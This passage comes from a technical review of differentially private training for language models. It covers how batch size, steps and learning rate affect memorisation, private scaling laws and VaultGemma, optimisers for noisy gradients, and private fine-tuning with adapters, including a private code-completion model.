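| Setting doubled | Llama 2: authors with correct genre | GPT-2: ratio of secret length to prompt length |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | +2.0 percentage points | +0.09 |
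| Number of steps | +3.3 percentage points | +0.26 |
| Learning rate | +4.7 percentage points | +0.35 |

Standard advice for DP-SGD is to use large batches with a high learning rate, and to train for many steps. All three choices improve accuracy at a given epsilon, but they also increased memorisation in these experiments. A developer who tunes only for accuracy will therefore tend to choose a model that memorises more, even though the reported privacy guarantee stays the same.

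Epsilon does not reflect these differences, partly because it is an upper limit. With a learning rate of zero, the model would not change and would memorise nothing from the new data, but the calculated epsilon would be the same as for a high learning rate.

Hu and colleagues used an audit developed by Panda and colleagues to test whether their models differed in true epsilon, meaning the actual privacy loss from releasing only the finished model. The audit's lower bounds on epsilon varied with the settings but had almost no correlation with memorisation (rank correlation −0.13). They followed the models' general performance much more closely. The experiment could not determine whether the audit was too weak to detect the true differences or the true epsilon doesn't predict this kind of memorisation.

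Models with the same epsilon at one delta can also have different epsilons at other deltas. Hu and colleagues calculated the privacy guarantees of three training runs of 150, 500 and 2,000 steps, which had the same sampling rate and an epsilon of 4 at a delta of 10⁻⁶. At smaller deltas, the longest run had the smallest epsilon. It should therefore protect long random secrets best, but in the fine-tuning experiments, models trained for more steps memorised more. Hu and colleagues did not resolve this conflict.

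The results are consistent with differential privacy, because the guarantee in this study covers one training example, while a phone number in an email signature can recur in many emails. In the largest version of the author profiles, four times the original size, a fact that appears in four examples has an epsilon of at least 32 when the stated epsilon is 8. The guarantee also protects a genre less than a card number, because a genre is much easier to guess.

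### Choosing settings with memorisation in mind

A memorisation test on one model does not guarantee similar results for other models with the same epsilon. Suppose a company finds that a model with an epsilon of 8 reveals almost none of its training data, and then adopts 8 as its standard. A later model with the same epsilon but a higher learning rate could reveal far more. Even a later model with an epsilon of 4 could reveal more than the one the company tested. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the training settings.

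Lowering epsilon is still the most dependable way to reduce memorisation, because it strengthens the guarantee and also narrowed the spread between settings. At a fixed epsilon, Hu and colleagues suggest three rules for comparing two candidates:

1. If one candidate has a smaller or equal batch size, number of steps and learning rate, with at least one of them smaller, prefer it.
2. If the learning rate and the total number of records processed are the same, prefer the larger batch.
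3. If the product of batch size, steps and learning rate is the same, prefer the lower learning rate.

The second rule partly reconciles these findings with the usual preference for large batches. Doubling the batch increases memorisation slightly, but halving the number of steps reduces it by more. Here are three candidates with the same product, and the change that the Llama 2 coefficients predict:

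| Candidate | Batch size | Steps | Learning rate | Records processed | Authors with correct genre, compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 256,000 | – |
| B | 512 | 500 | 0.001 | 256,000 | −1.3 percentage points |
| C | 512 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 512,000 | −2.7 percentage points |

Candidate B processes as many records as A, while C takes twice the computation. The developer has to recalculate the noise multiplier for each candidate. For example, B needs a larger multiplier than A to keep the same epsilon, because doubling the sampling rate raises epsilon more than halving the number of steps lowers it. The predicted differences are rough, since Hu and colleagues intended their regression to indicate the direction of each effect.

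To select a model, Hu and colleagues first discarded every candidate below a minimum accuracy. They then applied the third, second and first rules, in that order. If several candidates remained, they took the least accurate. The selected models consistently memorised much less than the most accurate candidate did. A developer who follows this procedure on private data still has to account for the privacy loss from the tuning runs, which Hu and colleagues left out.

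If the accuracy loss at a small epsilon is unacceptable, weak noise may still be worth adding as a backup for other protections. *Just Fine-tune Twice* (2022) describes a method that uses software to find and remove secrets before the first of two rounds of fine-tuning. When the researchers made the software miss a six-digit canary, exposure rose. Weak noise in the first round kept exposure low even when the software missed the canary ten times. A second round of private fine-tuning then improved the model's perplexity while exposure stayed low.

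When weak noise gives a large epsilon, the evidence of protection comes from memorisation tests. A developer who relies on weak noise should therefore report those tests alongside epsilon, including the number of copies of each canary and the training settings.

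## Pre-training with noise: perplexity, batch size and compute

In pre-training, a language model starts from random weights and learns from a large, general collection of text. This stage uses most of the data and computation. Until 2025, the largest models trained with DP had hundreds of millions of weights, because private training needs very large batches, which would have taken too much computation with bigger models.

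A developer with a fixed amount of computation can use it for a larger model, larger batches or more steps. For ordinary training, scaling laws show how to divide it. These curves, fitted to many small training runs, predict the loss of a large one. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) works out the equivalent laws for training with noise.

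### Predicting the loss

The private scaling law predicts the loss from the number of weights M, the number of steps T and the noise-batch ratio r, which is the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient:

r = σ · C / B

Epsilon and dataset size don't appear, because they affect learning mainly through the amount of noise. One training run therefore represents every combination of epsilon, dataset size and batch size that gives the same r.

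McKenna and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a model that fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one. The versions ranged from 4.5 million to 778 million weights, and the text, about 3.3 billion words, came in sequences of 512 tokens. They tried 18 noise-batch ratios, each half the previous one, from 2⁻⁶ down to 2⁻²³, and also trained without noise. Every run used Adam, a clipping norm of 1 and real batches of 1,024 sequences, for up to 128,000 steps. For the noisy runs they tried three learning rates. They recorded the average loss every 100 steps, and turned these measurements into a prediction as follows:

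1. Smooth each curve with a rolling average, then adjust the values so that the loss never rises with more steps and never falls with more noise.
2. Extend each curve beyond 128,000 steps by fitting L = E + A/T^α, where E is the loss that the curve would eventually approach.
3. Interpolate between the measured values of M, T and r on logarithmic scales.

They also tried a single formula, which adds a noise term to a well-known scaling law for ordinary training:

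L = E + a/M^α + b/n^β + c · r^γ

Here n is the number of examples processed. The formula worked at low losses but failed when noise was high, because the effect of r on the loss follows an S-shaped curve rather than a power law. A more complicated version fitted better, but the main results use the interpolation.

To find the best settings, the researchers start from a compute budget, measured in floating-point operations:

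Compute ≈ 6 · M · B · S · T

where S is the number of tokens per sequence. They list the combinations of M, B and T that cost this much, use a privacy accountant to find the noise each one needs, and look up the predicted loss. The formula leaves out clipping and noise generation, which add little.

The weak point is the assumption that the real batch size does not matter once r is fixed. In a test with the smallest model and r = 2⁻¹⁵, the loss was 3.59 with real batches of 128 sequences, 4.01 with 2,048 and 4.06 with 8,192. McKenna and colleagues expected larger batches to do at least as well and could not explain the result. They ruled out overfitting and a badly chosen learning rate as causes, and found the same behaviour in a separate training program. The curves for 2,048 and 8,192 were close, however, so the assumption looks safer at the batch sizes that private training uses.

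### Smaller models, larger batches

For a compute budget of 10²² operations, the optimal model has about 100 million weights under the private scaling law, compared with about 10 billion under ordinary scaling laws. The computation saved by training a smaller model goes into larger batches, which lower r.

The usual rule for ordinary training is 20 training tokens per weight. For epsilons between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues found that good ratios typically lie between 1,000 and 100,000. They compared three ways to spend 10¹⁹ operations on data from 10 million people, with one sequence from each:

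| Model | Weights | Batch size | Steps | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertLarge | 335 million | 1,295 | 7,500 | 15 |
| BertMedium | 41 million | 15,879 | 5,000 | 990 |
| BertTiny | 4.5 million | 283,061 | 2,500 | 80,000 |

BertLarge, which is close to what a developer would choose for ordinary training, had a very poor predicted loss for most epsilons. The best of the three configurations depended on epsilon, so keeping one configuration while varying epsilon, as many papers do, makes some noise levels look worse than necessary. With the best settings for each epsilon, training needed a fifth of the computation to reach about the same loss as the best of the three configurations.

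Many combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps come within 1% of the lowest loss, so the developer doesn't have to find the exact optimum. McKenna and colleagues suggest choosing a smaller model from these because it takes less compute to run after training. Batch size had the strongest effect, so it deserves the most care. In three examples at an epsilon of 8, McKenna and colleagues also calculated how easily an attacker could tell whether a record was in the training data. Above a certain batch size, both this risk and the predicted loss could only get worse.

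Even with the privacy guarantee weakened to an epsilon of 1,000, which offers no meaningful protection against this kind of attack, the best number of tokens per weight behaved more like it did at an epsilon of 1 than like it does without noise.

The best batch size also depends on what the developer holds constant. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) examined adapting existing models with a fixed number of passes through the data, where doubling the batch halves the number of steps. The best batch size was smaller when epsilon was smaller. McKenna and colleagues found a slight trend the other way in pre-training with fixed compute, so advice from one setting may not apply to the other.

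### When more compute stops helping

Enlarging the batch lowers r only up to a point. The approximate formula for the privacy of a whole run was μ = q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)). When σ is well above 1, the term e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ². Replacing q with B/N and rearranging gives

σ/B ≈ √T / (N · μ)

The right-hand side does not depend on the batch size. Doubling the batch size means each record is used twice as often, which requires twice the noise, so the ratio of noise to batch size stays the same. Only more data, a weaker privacy guarantee or fewer training steps can lower this ratio further.

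Here are approximate values for an epsilon of 4, a delta of 10⁻⁸ and 16,000 steps, with C = 1. Each row costs ten times as much computation as the one above:

| Batch size | σ with 10 million records | r with 10 million records | r with 20 million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.53 | 53 millionths | 45 millionths |
| 100,000 | 1.9 | 19 millionths | 11 millionths |
| 1,000,000 | 17.7 | 17.7 millionths | 8.9 millionths |

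With 10 million records, the first tenfold increase in compute cuts the noise by almost two thirds, and the second by only 7%. Doubling the data hardly reduces the noise with the smallest batch but halves it with the largest. This calculation needs no training runs, so a developer can do it with a privacy accountant before buying computing time.

McKenna and colleagues estimated the lowest loss that each dataset and epsilon allow once further compute brings almost no benefit:

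| People in the dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 | 4.63 |
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

Ten times as much data lowers the loss about as much as raising epsilon sixteenfold. For example, 10 million people at an epsilon of 4 give a loss of 2.81, and 1 million people at an epsilon of 64 give 2.82. At an epsilon of 1, going from 10 million to 100 million people lowers the loss from 3.73 to 2.26, which is a fall in perplexity over the masked words from 42 to 9.6. A developer with a small dataset therefore can't get a good private model just by using more compute.

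The compute needed to reach these losses also varies widely. With 1 million people and an epsilon of 1, more compute stops helping beyond about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, with a model of 4.6 million weights. With 100 million people and an epsilon of 4, it stops helping beyond 4 × 10²² operations, with a model of 330 million weights. The values for a billion people are less certain because the recommended model has 330 million weights at every epsilon, which may reflect the limited range of models tested. The predictions for the smaller datasets also assume many passes through the data, while the experiments made slightly less than one.

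### VaultGemma's training run

Sinha and McKenna used the scaling law to decide how much computation a private model with a billion weights would need and how to divide it. The settings given earlier (100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.614, for an epsilon of 2) show what the run involved:

Tokens per step = 517,989 × 1,024 ≈ 530 million

Tokens in the whole run = 530 million × 100,000 ≈ 53 trillion

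Passes through the 13 trillion tokens of data ≈ 4

Tokens per weight ≈ 53,000

Compute ≈ 6 × 10⁹ × 5.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

Noise-batch ratio = 0.614 / 517,989 ≈ 1.2 millionths

By the rule of 20 tokens per weight, an ordinary model of this size would need about 20 billion tokens, so VaultGemma's run was over 2,600 times as long. In practice the difference is smaller, because developers often train small models for much longer than the rule suggests to make them better at a given size.

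VaultGemma's noise-batch ratio lies between 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻¹⁹, within the range McKenna and colleagues had tested. This is about 16 times the floor that the formula above gives for its data, number of steps and guarantee, so larger batches would have reduced the ratio considerably. Compute limited this run more than data did, unlike runs on most of the smaller datasets in the table.

Before the run, the team refined the prediction method. The original experiments had used the loss partway through a long run as the loss for a short one. At that point the learning rate had not fallen as far as it would by the end of a short run, which made short runs look worse than they are. Sinha and McKenna instead trained each configuration for five different lengths and used only the final losses. They also tried seven learning rates for each combination of model size and noise, fitted a parabola to the losses,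 and chose the learning rate at its lowest point.

The final loss was within 1% of the prediction. At a loss of 2.5, for example, a 1% error would change perplexity by about 2.5%. This is good evidence that the method, originally tested on BERT, also works for a model that predicts the next token. But it is a single run, and the team had refitted the law for this purpose, so it doesn't confirm every number in the 2025 tables.

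Sinha and McKenna also report that several configurations had similar predicted losses. The choice of short sequences limits the finished model to 1,024 tokens of input.

### How far private pre-training lags behind

Sinha and McKenna compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size trained without DP, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on seven standard tests, with the score that random guessing would give:

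| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 25 | 39.1 | 47.9 | 61.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 71.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 25 | 26.5 | 39.8 | 38.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 77.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
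| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | – | 49.3 |

Sinha and McKenna based their estimate of a five-year lag on this comparison. The gap is closer to six years, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and VaultGemma from September 2025. On the six tests that all three models took, GPT-2 averages 46.2%, VaultGemma 43.1% and Gemma 3 1B 59.4%. VaultGemma is clearly ahead of GPT-2 only on TriviaQA and is well behind on HellaSwag. Their near-tie on BoolQ means little, because about 62% of the correct answers are "yes" and a model could match both scores by always answering "yes".

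Some of GPT-2's lead may come from how the tests were run. Its ARC-Challenge score is higher than Gemma 3 1B's, although it did far worse on the easier questions from the same collection. Without ARC-Challenge, the averages are 47.5% for GPT-2 and 46.4% for VaultGemma. The HellaSwag conditions are also unclear, because the technical report lists VaultGemma's score without worked examples in the prompt, while Google's model card lists the same score with ten. Perplexity would not give a fair comparison either, because the two models split text into different tokens, so their losses per token are not comparable.

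Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B comes from improvements unrelated to privacy, because VaultGemma used the data and older training recipe of Gemma 2. The gap therefore doesn't isolate the effect of noise. The proper non-private baseline would be the same VaultGemma model trained with the same data, batches and steps but without clipping or noise. The published comparison does not include one.

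Measuring the lag in years also leaves out the resources used in training. VaultGemma only roughly matched GPT-2, despite having far more data, newer methods and a training run on 2,048 specialised chips.

Non-private models have improved since then. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced a newer Gemma model in June, which works with more than text and runs on a laptop. Its 12 billion weights make it too large for a direct comparison, but it shows what a developer gives up by starting from VaultGemma. No larger language model pre-trained with DP seems to have appeared by late 2026. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), from November, still uses VaultGemma as its privately pre-trained model. If nothing better exists, private pre-training was about seven years behind non-private pre-training by the end of 2026.

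### Optimisers for noisy gradients

A better optimiser could narrow the gap without weakening the privacy guarantee. McKenna and colleagues used Adam throughout. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so that weights with small gradients still move. With DP, every weight receives the same amount of noise, and the recent gradients mostly reflect that noise. The divisors are therefore nearly equal, so Adam behaves much like plain DP-SGD. A corrected version, DP-AdamBC, subtracts the noise's known contribution when computing the divisors.

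In 2026, several groups tested Muon, an optimiser that works on whole layers. The weights of a layer form a matrix, and so does their gradient. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Muon keeps the patterns of the averaged recent gradients but sets all the strengths to about 1. This is called orthogonalising the update:

G = U · Σ · Vᵀ becomes U · Vᵀ

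where the columns of U and V describe the patterns and Σ holds their strengths. The program approximates this with about five rounds of matrix multiplication.

Suppose a noisy gradient consists of a real pattern with strength 3 and a pattern of pure noise with strength 0.5. Plain gradient descent moves the weights six times as far along the real pattern as along the noise, whereas Muon moves them equally far along both. Equal steps may help in ordinary training, where weak patterns can still be informative, but with DP many weak patterns are pure noise.

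Muon has an advantage under clipping. Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* that clipping mainly shortens the average gradient, and Muon's update does not depend on its length. The remaining error depends only on how much the gradients of different records vary. However, their convergence theorem does not cover any of the settings in their language experiments, so it can't explain those results.

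Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, measured how the noise shrinks as batches grow. They used an image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures at an epsilon of 4, and averaged over the first pass through the data:

| Batch size | σ | Length of the gradient | Length of the noise | Gradient divided by noise |
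|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 5.71 | 0.06 |
| 1,024 | 1.38 | 0.57 | 2.23 | 0.25 |
| 4,096 | 2.49 | 1.76 | 1.01 | 1.75 |

Increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 makes the batch 16 times as large, but the noise multiplier only has to rise 2.8-fold to keep the same epsilon. The noise in the average gradient therefore shrinks by a factor of 5.7.

Muon needs the strongest real pattern to stand out from the noise. For a layer with m rows and n columns, Shanmugam and colleagues derived this condition:

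B > σ · C · (√m + √n) / gap

The gap is the difference in strength between the two strongest patterns of the clean gradient. One of the largest layers examined has 512 rows, 4,608 columns and a gap of 0.27. With σ = 0.88 and C = 1, the batch size must exceed about 295, so 256 is too small. Above the threshold, orthogonalising improved accuracy by up to 20.9% over DP-SGD. Below it, the update is nearly random and orthogonalising makes results worse.

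The gains in language modelling have been much smaller. Gaponov and colleagues trained a model with 30 million weights from scratch on about 586,000 sequences of web text, at an epsilon of 8. Without DP, Muon was best at every batch size. With batches of 1,024, its loss was 4.10, compared with 4.82 for Adam, or a perplexity of 60 compared with 124. With DP, the best optimiser depended on the batch:

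| Batch size | Best private optimiser |
|---|---|
| Up to 256 | Muon, by at most 0.09 nats |
| 512 to 2,048 | Adam |
| 4,096 and above | Scion, a relative of Muon |

Adam had the lowest private loss, 6.33 with batches of 1,024, while Muon's best was 6.51 with batches of 2,048. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 560 and 670, so none of the private models had learned much. We would expect this from the scaling law, because the experiment used 20 tokens per weight and a small dataset, which suits ordinary training but not private training. Each result comes from a single run. The pattern is nearly the reverse of the pattern for images, where orthogonalising helped most with large batches, so the threshold for images does not reliably predict what will work for text.

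In *DP-Muon*, Kim and Fan (2026) tested a correction for a side effect of Muon. Muon's matrix calculation is nonlinear, so noise with an average of zero can still shift the average result. For example, squaring 3 after adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives 10 on average instead of 9. Adding a second dose of independent noise of the same size before squaring raises the average to 11. The difference of 1 estimates the original shift, and subtracting it from 10 gives 9. Kim and Fan apply the same idea to the matrix calculation. The correction leaves epsilon unchanged.

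They fine-tuned GPT-2 to turn structured data into sentences and measured the loss on unseen examples:

| Optimiser | Loss at ε = 1 | Loss at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 0.611 | 0.572 |
| DP-Adam | 0.571 | 0.519 |
| DP-AdamBC | 0.572 | 0.516 |
| Muon | 0.5673 | 0.5133 |
| Muon with correction | 0.5667 | 0.5128 |

At an epsilon of 8, corrected Muon lowers perplexity from 1.681 with DP-Adam to 1.670, an improvement of less than 1%. Most of that improvement comes from Muon itself rather than the correction. Replacing plain DP-SGD with DP-Adam lowers perplexity much more, but DP-SGD's best learning rate was at the edge of the range tested, so better tuning might have improved its result. The table shows runs with one random seed.

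None of these experiments used batches nearly as large as VaultGemma's. At that scale, the strongest noise pattern in a feedforward layer would have a strength of less than 0.0002C, so real patterns should be much easier to distinguish from noise. Muon might therefore help more in large private pre-training runs than in the small language experiments, but this needs a direct test. For now, Adam with well-chosen batch sizes is the safer choice for pre-training.

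Any new optimiser also has to be tuned. In the language experiments, Muon's best learning rate rose from 0.05 for batches of up to 512 to 0.2 for batches of 8,192 or more, while Adam's stayed between 0.001 and 0.003. Repeating this search at full scale would take too much compute. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) derives rules for transferring settings from narrow models and small batches to wider models and larger batches. These rules apply when noise outweighs the gradient. The very large batches used in private pre-training make the noise relatively small, so simpler rules for clipping alone apply. The range between these two cases is still unexplored, as is the transfer from shallow to deep networks, where noise builds up from layer to layer.

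## Fine-tuning with noise

A developer with a private collection of emails or source code usually takes a language model that somebody else has pre-trained without noise on public text, and fine-tunes it on the private data with DP-SGD. The privacy guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, but the noise reduces accuracy far less than it would if the model were trained from scratch with DP-SGD.

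Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, trained GPT-2 to turn table entries about restaurants into sentences, using just over 40,000 examples. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference sentences on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Starting point | BLEU without noise | BLEU at ε = 8 | Cost of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
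| Pre-trained weights | 69.5 | 63.2 | 6.3 |
| Random weights | 65.7 | 24.2 | 41.5 |

Without noise, pre-training adds less than 4 points. With noise it adds 39, so it must do more than supply general knowledge of language.

### Why pre-trained models tolerate noise

Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?*, suggest that pre-training helps by giving the weights a better starting position. They picture the loss as a landscape with many valleys, some deeper than others. Training first has to move the weights into one of these valleys, and the slopes at this stage can be so gentle that noise pushes the weights the wrong way. Pre-training completes this stage without noise, leaving fine-tuning the easier task of reaching the bottom of the valley.

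They tested this on small images by allowing a fixed number of training passes with little or no noise. Accuracy was highest when all of those passes came at the start. They also measured the loss at weights interpolated between those of three speech recognisers. The model with public pre-training and noisy fine-tuning lay in the same valley of the loss as one trained entirely on public data, while the model trained with noise from the start lay in a different one.

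Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, look at how sharply the landscape curves. Noise moves every weight by a random amount, which does little harm where the loss is flat. On average, the noise in one step of plain gradient descent raises the loss by about

½ · η² · (σC/B)² · tr(H)

where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures along all the weights. In an image classifier trained from scratch, this sum rose to a large value within 5 epochs and stayed there until about epoch 40. During fine-tuning it fell quickly.

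A third explanation for why noise doesn't overwhelm the gradients when millions of weights are fine-tuned is that a few directions dominate the gradients, while most of the noise, which has a component for every weight, lies in other directions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, fine-tuned about 7 million weights of a small language model to recognise positive and negative reviews. Accuracy was about 90% at an epsilon of 8 and 92% without noise. A few directions dominated the gradients they collected from 2,000 updates. When they kept only the part of each gradient in the top 100 directions, and still added noise to all 7 million weights, the model did as well as before. The noise has a length of about 10σC/B within those 100 directions, compared with 2,600σC/B overall.

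The three explanations are compatible, because a valley that is flat in all but a few directions has little total curvature, and most of the noise there does no harm. The evidence doesn't show which effect matters most, since much of it comes from images and speech, and Li, Liu and colleagues call their own experiment an incomplete validation. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) adds that private training benefits from useful features the model has already learned from public data.

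The developer should leave the model as little as possible to learn from scratch. Classifiers usually get a new final layer with random weights, which training must then adjust. Li, Tramèr and colleagues instead added "It is" and a blank to each review, and compared the probabilities the model gave to "awesome" and "terrible" in the blank. At an epsilon of 8, this raised one model's accuracy from 85.9% to 92.1%.

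### Early results: larger batches, smaller clipping norms

In their 2022 experiment with GPT-2 and WikiText-103, Stock and colleagues reached a perplexity of 45 with noise, compared with 38 without. They used batches of 1,024 and froze the layer that converts tokens into numbers. They did not state the epsilon for this model, so the result doesn't show how much a particular privacy guarantee raises perplexity.

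The 2021 study does give epsilons. It fine-tuned three models on about 130,000 examples of casual dialogue, with these perplexities:

| Model | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24.6 | 23.6 | 18.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 20.7 | 19.3 | 15.4 |
| DialoGPT medium | 17.6 | 16.8 | 14.3 |

At an epsilon of 8, noise raised perplexity by 18% to 27%. A better starting model can make up for that. DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 already trained on conversations, did better at an epsilon of 3 than the small GPT-2 did without noise.

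These results depended on large batches and a high learning rate, whereas developers normally fine-tune with small batches and a low learning rate. With noise and a fixed number of passes through the data, the usual settings did considerably worse.

The approximate privacy formula helps to explain why. Suppose a developer has 50,000 records and can afford ten passes at an epsilon of 3 and a delta of 10⁻⁶. Larger batches leave fewer steps, so the learning rate has to rise in proportion if the weights are to travel equally far. Over T steps of plain gradient descent, the noise in each weight adds up to a standard deviation of η · (σC/B) · √T:

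| Batch size | Steps | σ | Learning rate (relative) | Accumulated noise (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.78 | 1 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 250 | 1.18 | 4 | 76% |
| 8,000 | 62 | 2.07 | 16 | 66% |
| 32,000 | 16 | 3.97 | 64 | 64% |

The last increase in batch size brings almost no improvement and leaves only 16 steps, each 64 times as long. Bu and colleagues also conclude from their curvature formula that batches should be large, but not too large.

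The best models also had a clipping norm small enough to shorten almost every gradient throughout training.

To save memory, Li, Tramèr and colleagues introduced ghost clipping, which computes the length of each record's gradient without storing the gradient itself. If a layer has input aₜ at position t in the text, and the loss has gradient gₜ with respect to the layer's output there, then

‖∇W‖² = Σₛ Σₜ (aₛ · aₜ)(gₛ · gₜ)

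The program uses the length of each record's gradient to scale down that record's loss, then runs a second backward pass that directly gives the sum of the clipped gradients. In tests, this used about a third as much memory as Opacus.

### Low-rank adapters

A developer doesn't have to train every weight. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) lists several alternatives, including training only the final layer or a short artificial prompt. The most widely used is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

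W′ = W + s · P · Q

P has r columns, Q has r rows, and s is a fixed scaling factor. One attention matrix in GPT-2 has 768 × 2,304 weights, or 1.77 million. With r = 2, its adapter has 2 × (768 + 2,304) = 6,144 weights. Adapters on two matrices in each of the 12 layers have about 110,600 weights in total, compared with 124 million in the whole model. The norm of the noise vector is therefore about 33 times smaller, and one record's gradient takes up 0.4 MB instead of 500 MB.

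Training fewer weights makes the noise vector shorter, but that doesn't guarantee a better model. The noise in any single direction is as large as before, and the adapter limits what the model can learn. In the restaurant task at an epsilon of 8, LoRA scored 63.4 with about 150,000 trainable weights, and full fine-tuning scored 63.2. Another method, which learns a prefix for each layer, scored only 49.3 with about 10 million trainable weights.

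Zeroth-order methods add noise to only one number per step, the change in loss when all the weights move along a random direction. However, a single direction captures very little of the gradient. Ertan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *PACZero* that all published private versions still have a harsh trade-off between privacy and utility. Their own method replaces the differential privacy guarantee with one that hides which of 128 random halves of a dataset the developer used.

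Kunwar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Enhanced PEFT*, compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and an even smaller adapter on GPT-2. The smaller one, a tensor-train adapter, builds the correction from a chain of small arrays and has 66,000 weights on average, compared with 498,000 for LoRA. These are the perplexities on held-out text:

| Data | Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
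| Enron emails | Full | 28.8 | 27.1 | 24.9 | 14.3 |
| | LoRA | 29.3 | 27.6 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| | Tensor train | 27.5 | 26.6 | 25.0 | 20.1 |
| Penn Treebank | Full | 56.2 | 53.4 | 47.8 | 19.8 |
| | LoRA | 60.4 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 28.9 |
| | Tensor train | 58.5 | 55.4 | 48.7 | 31.5 |

Without noise, training more weights was clearly better. With noise, full fine-tuning and the smallest adapter performed similarly, and LoRA performed worst. But the batches held only 32 records, which probably made noise seem to hurt performance more than it has to. The tensor-train adapters also used a much higher learning rate than LoRA, which may explain part of their lead.

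Kunwar and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell which records a model had trained on. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 50%. On the Enron emails at an epsilon of 5, the AUC was 58% for LoRA and 52% for tensor-train adapters. But the tensor-train models in this test had a perplexity of 20.72 at every epsilon. These models had started from one already tuned on similar emails and may have learned almost nothing more, which would leave little new training data for the attack to detect.

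### A private code-completion model

Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, applied these methods to a much larger model. They work at JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, and started from the company's Mellum model, which has 4 billion weights and was pre-trained on more than 4 trillion tokens of public code. They fine-tuned it on JetBrains' own private code in the Kotlin language. They know of no earlier code-completion model with a formal privacy guarantee. JetBrains has not deployed the resulting research model.

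They used LoRA with r = 8, a clipping norm of 0.5, a noise multiplier of 0.2746 and batches of 512. One pass over 80,000 examples, or about 156 updates, gave an epsilon of about 30. They had also tried 4, 100 and 1,000, and judged 30 the best compromise. Their non-private baseline trained on 8 million examples:

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Without noise | With noise | Share of improvement kept |
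|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the correct code (ChrF++) | 69.3 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 92% |
| Rating by a language model (0 to 1) | 0.676 | 0.753 | 0.730 | 70% |
| Longest run of matching lines (score) | 0.532 | 0.643 | 0.613 | 73% |
| AUC of the membership attack | – | 0.901 | 0.606 | – |

Keeping 70% to 92% of the improvement with a hundredth of the data is a good result. Of the remaining differences, only the one in overlap score is statistically insignificant. The other two are several times their margins of error, though Grigorenko and colleagues call them insignificant too.

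The comparison also changes both the noise and the amount of data. Some of the lost quality may come from having fewer examples, and some of the drop in AUC may come from much shorter training. A model trained on the same 80,000 examples without noise would separate these effects from those of the noise. An AUC of 0.606 is still measurably better than guessing.

The formal guarantee is weak. The factor e^30 is about 10¹³, so the bound does not limit the chance of guessing a nine-digit number. For a random sixteen-digit number, it limits the chance of a correct guess to about 1 in 1,000, plus a delta that the paper does not state. The bound is tighter for long random access keys, which programmers sometimes leave in code, because they have far more possible values. The noise multiplier is also below the floor of about 0.31 that Ertan and van Dijk's formula gives for 156 steps. The evidence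 for this model's privacy therefore comes mainly from a single attack.

### The same epsilon, different perplexities

Two other studies from 2026 fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens over several rounds instead of predicting the next one. Their perplexities are not comparable with GPT-2's. Both studies used scientific papers as training text, LoRA with r = 1,024, a clipping norm of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁵:

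| Study | No noise | ε = 20 | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JUMP* (2026) | 4.66 | 7.05 | 7.89 | 18.67 |
| *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) | – | 12.35 | 12.74 | 13.18 |

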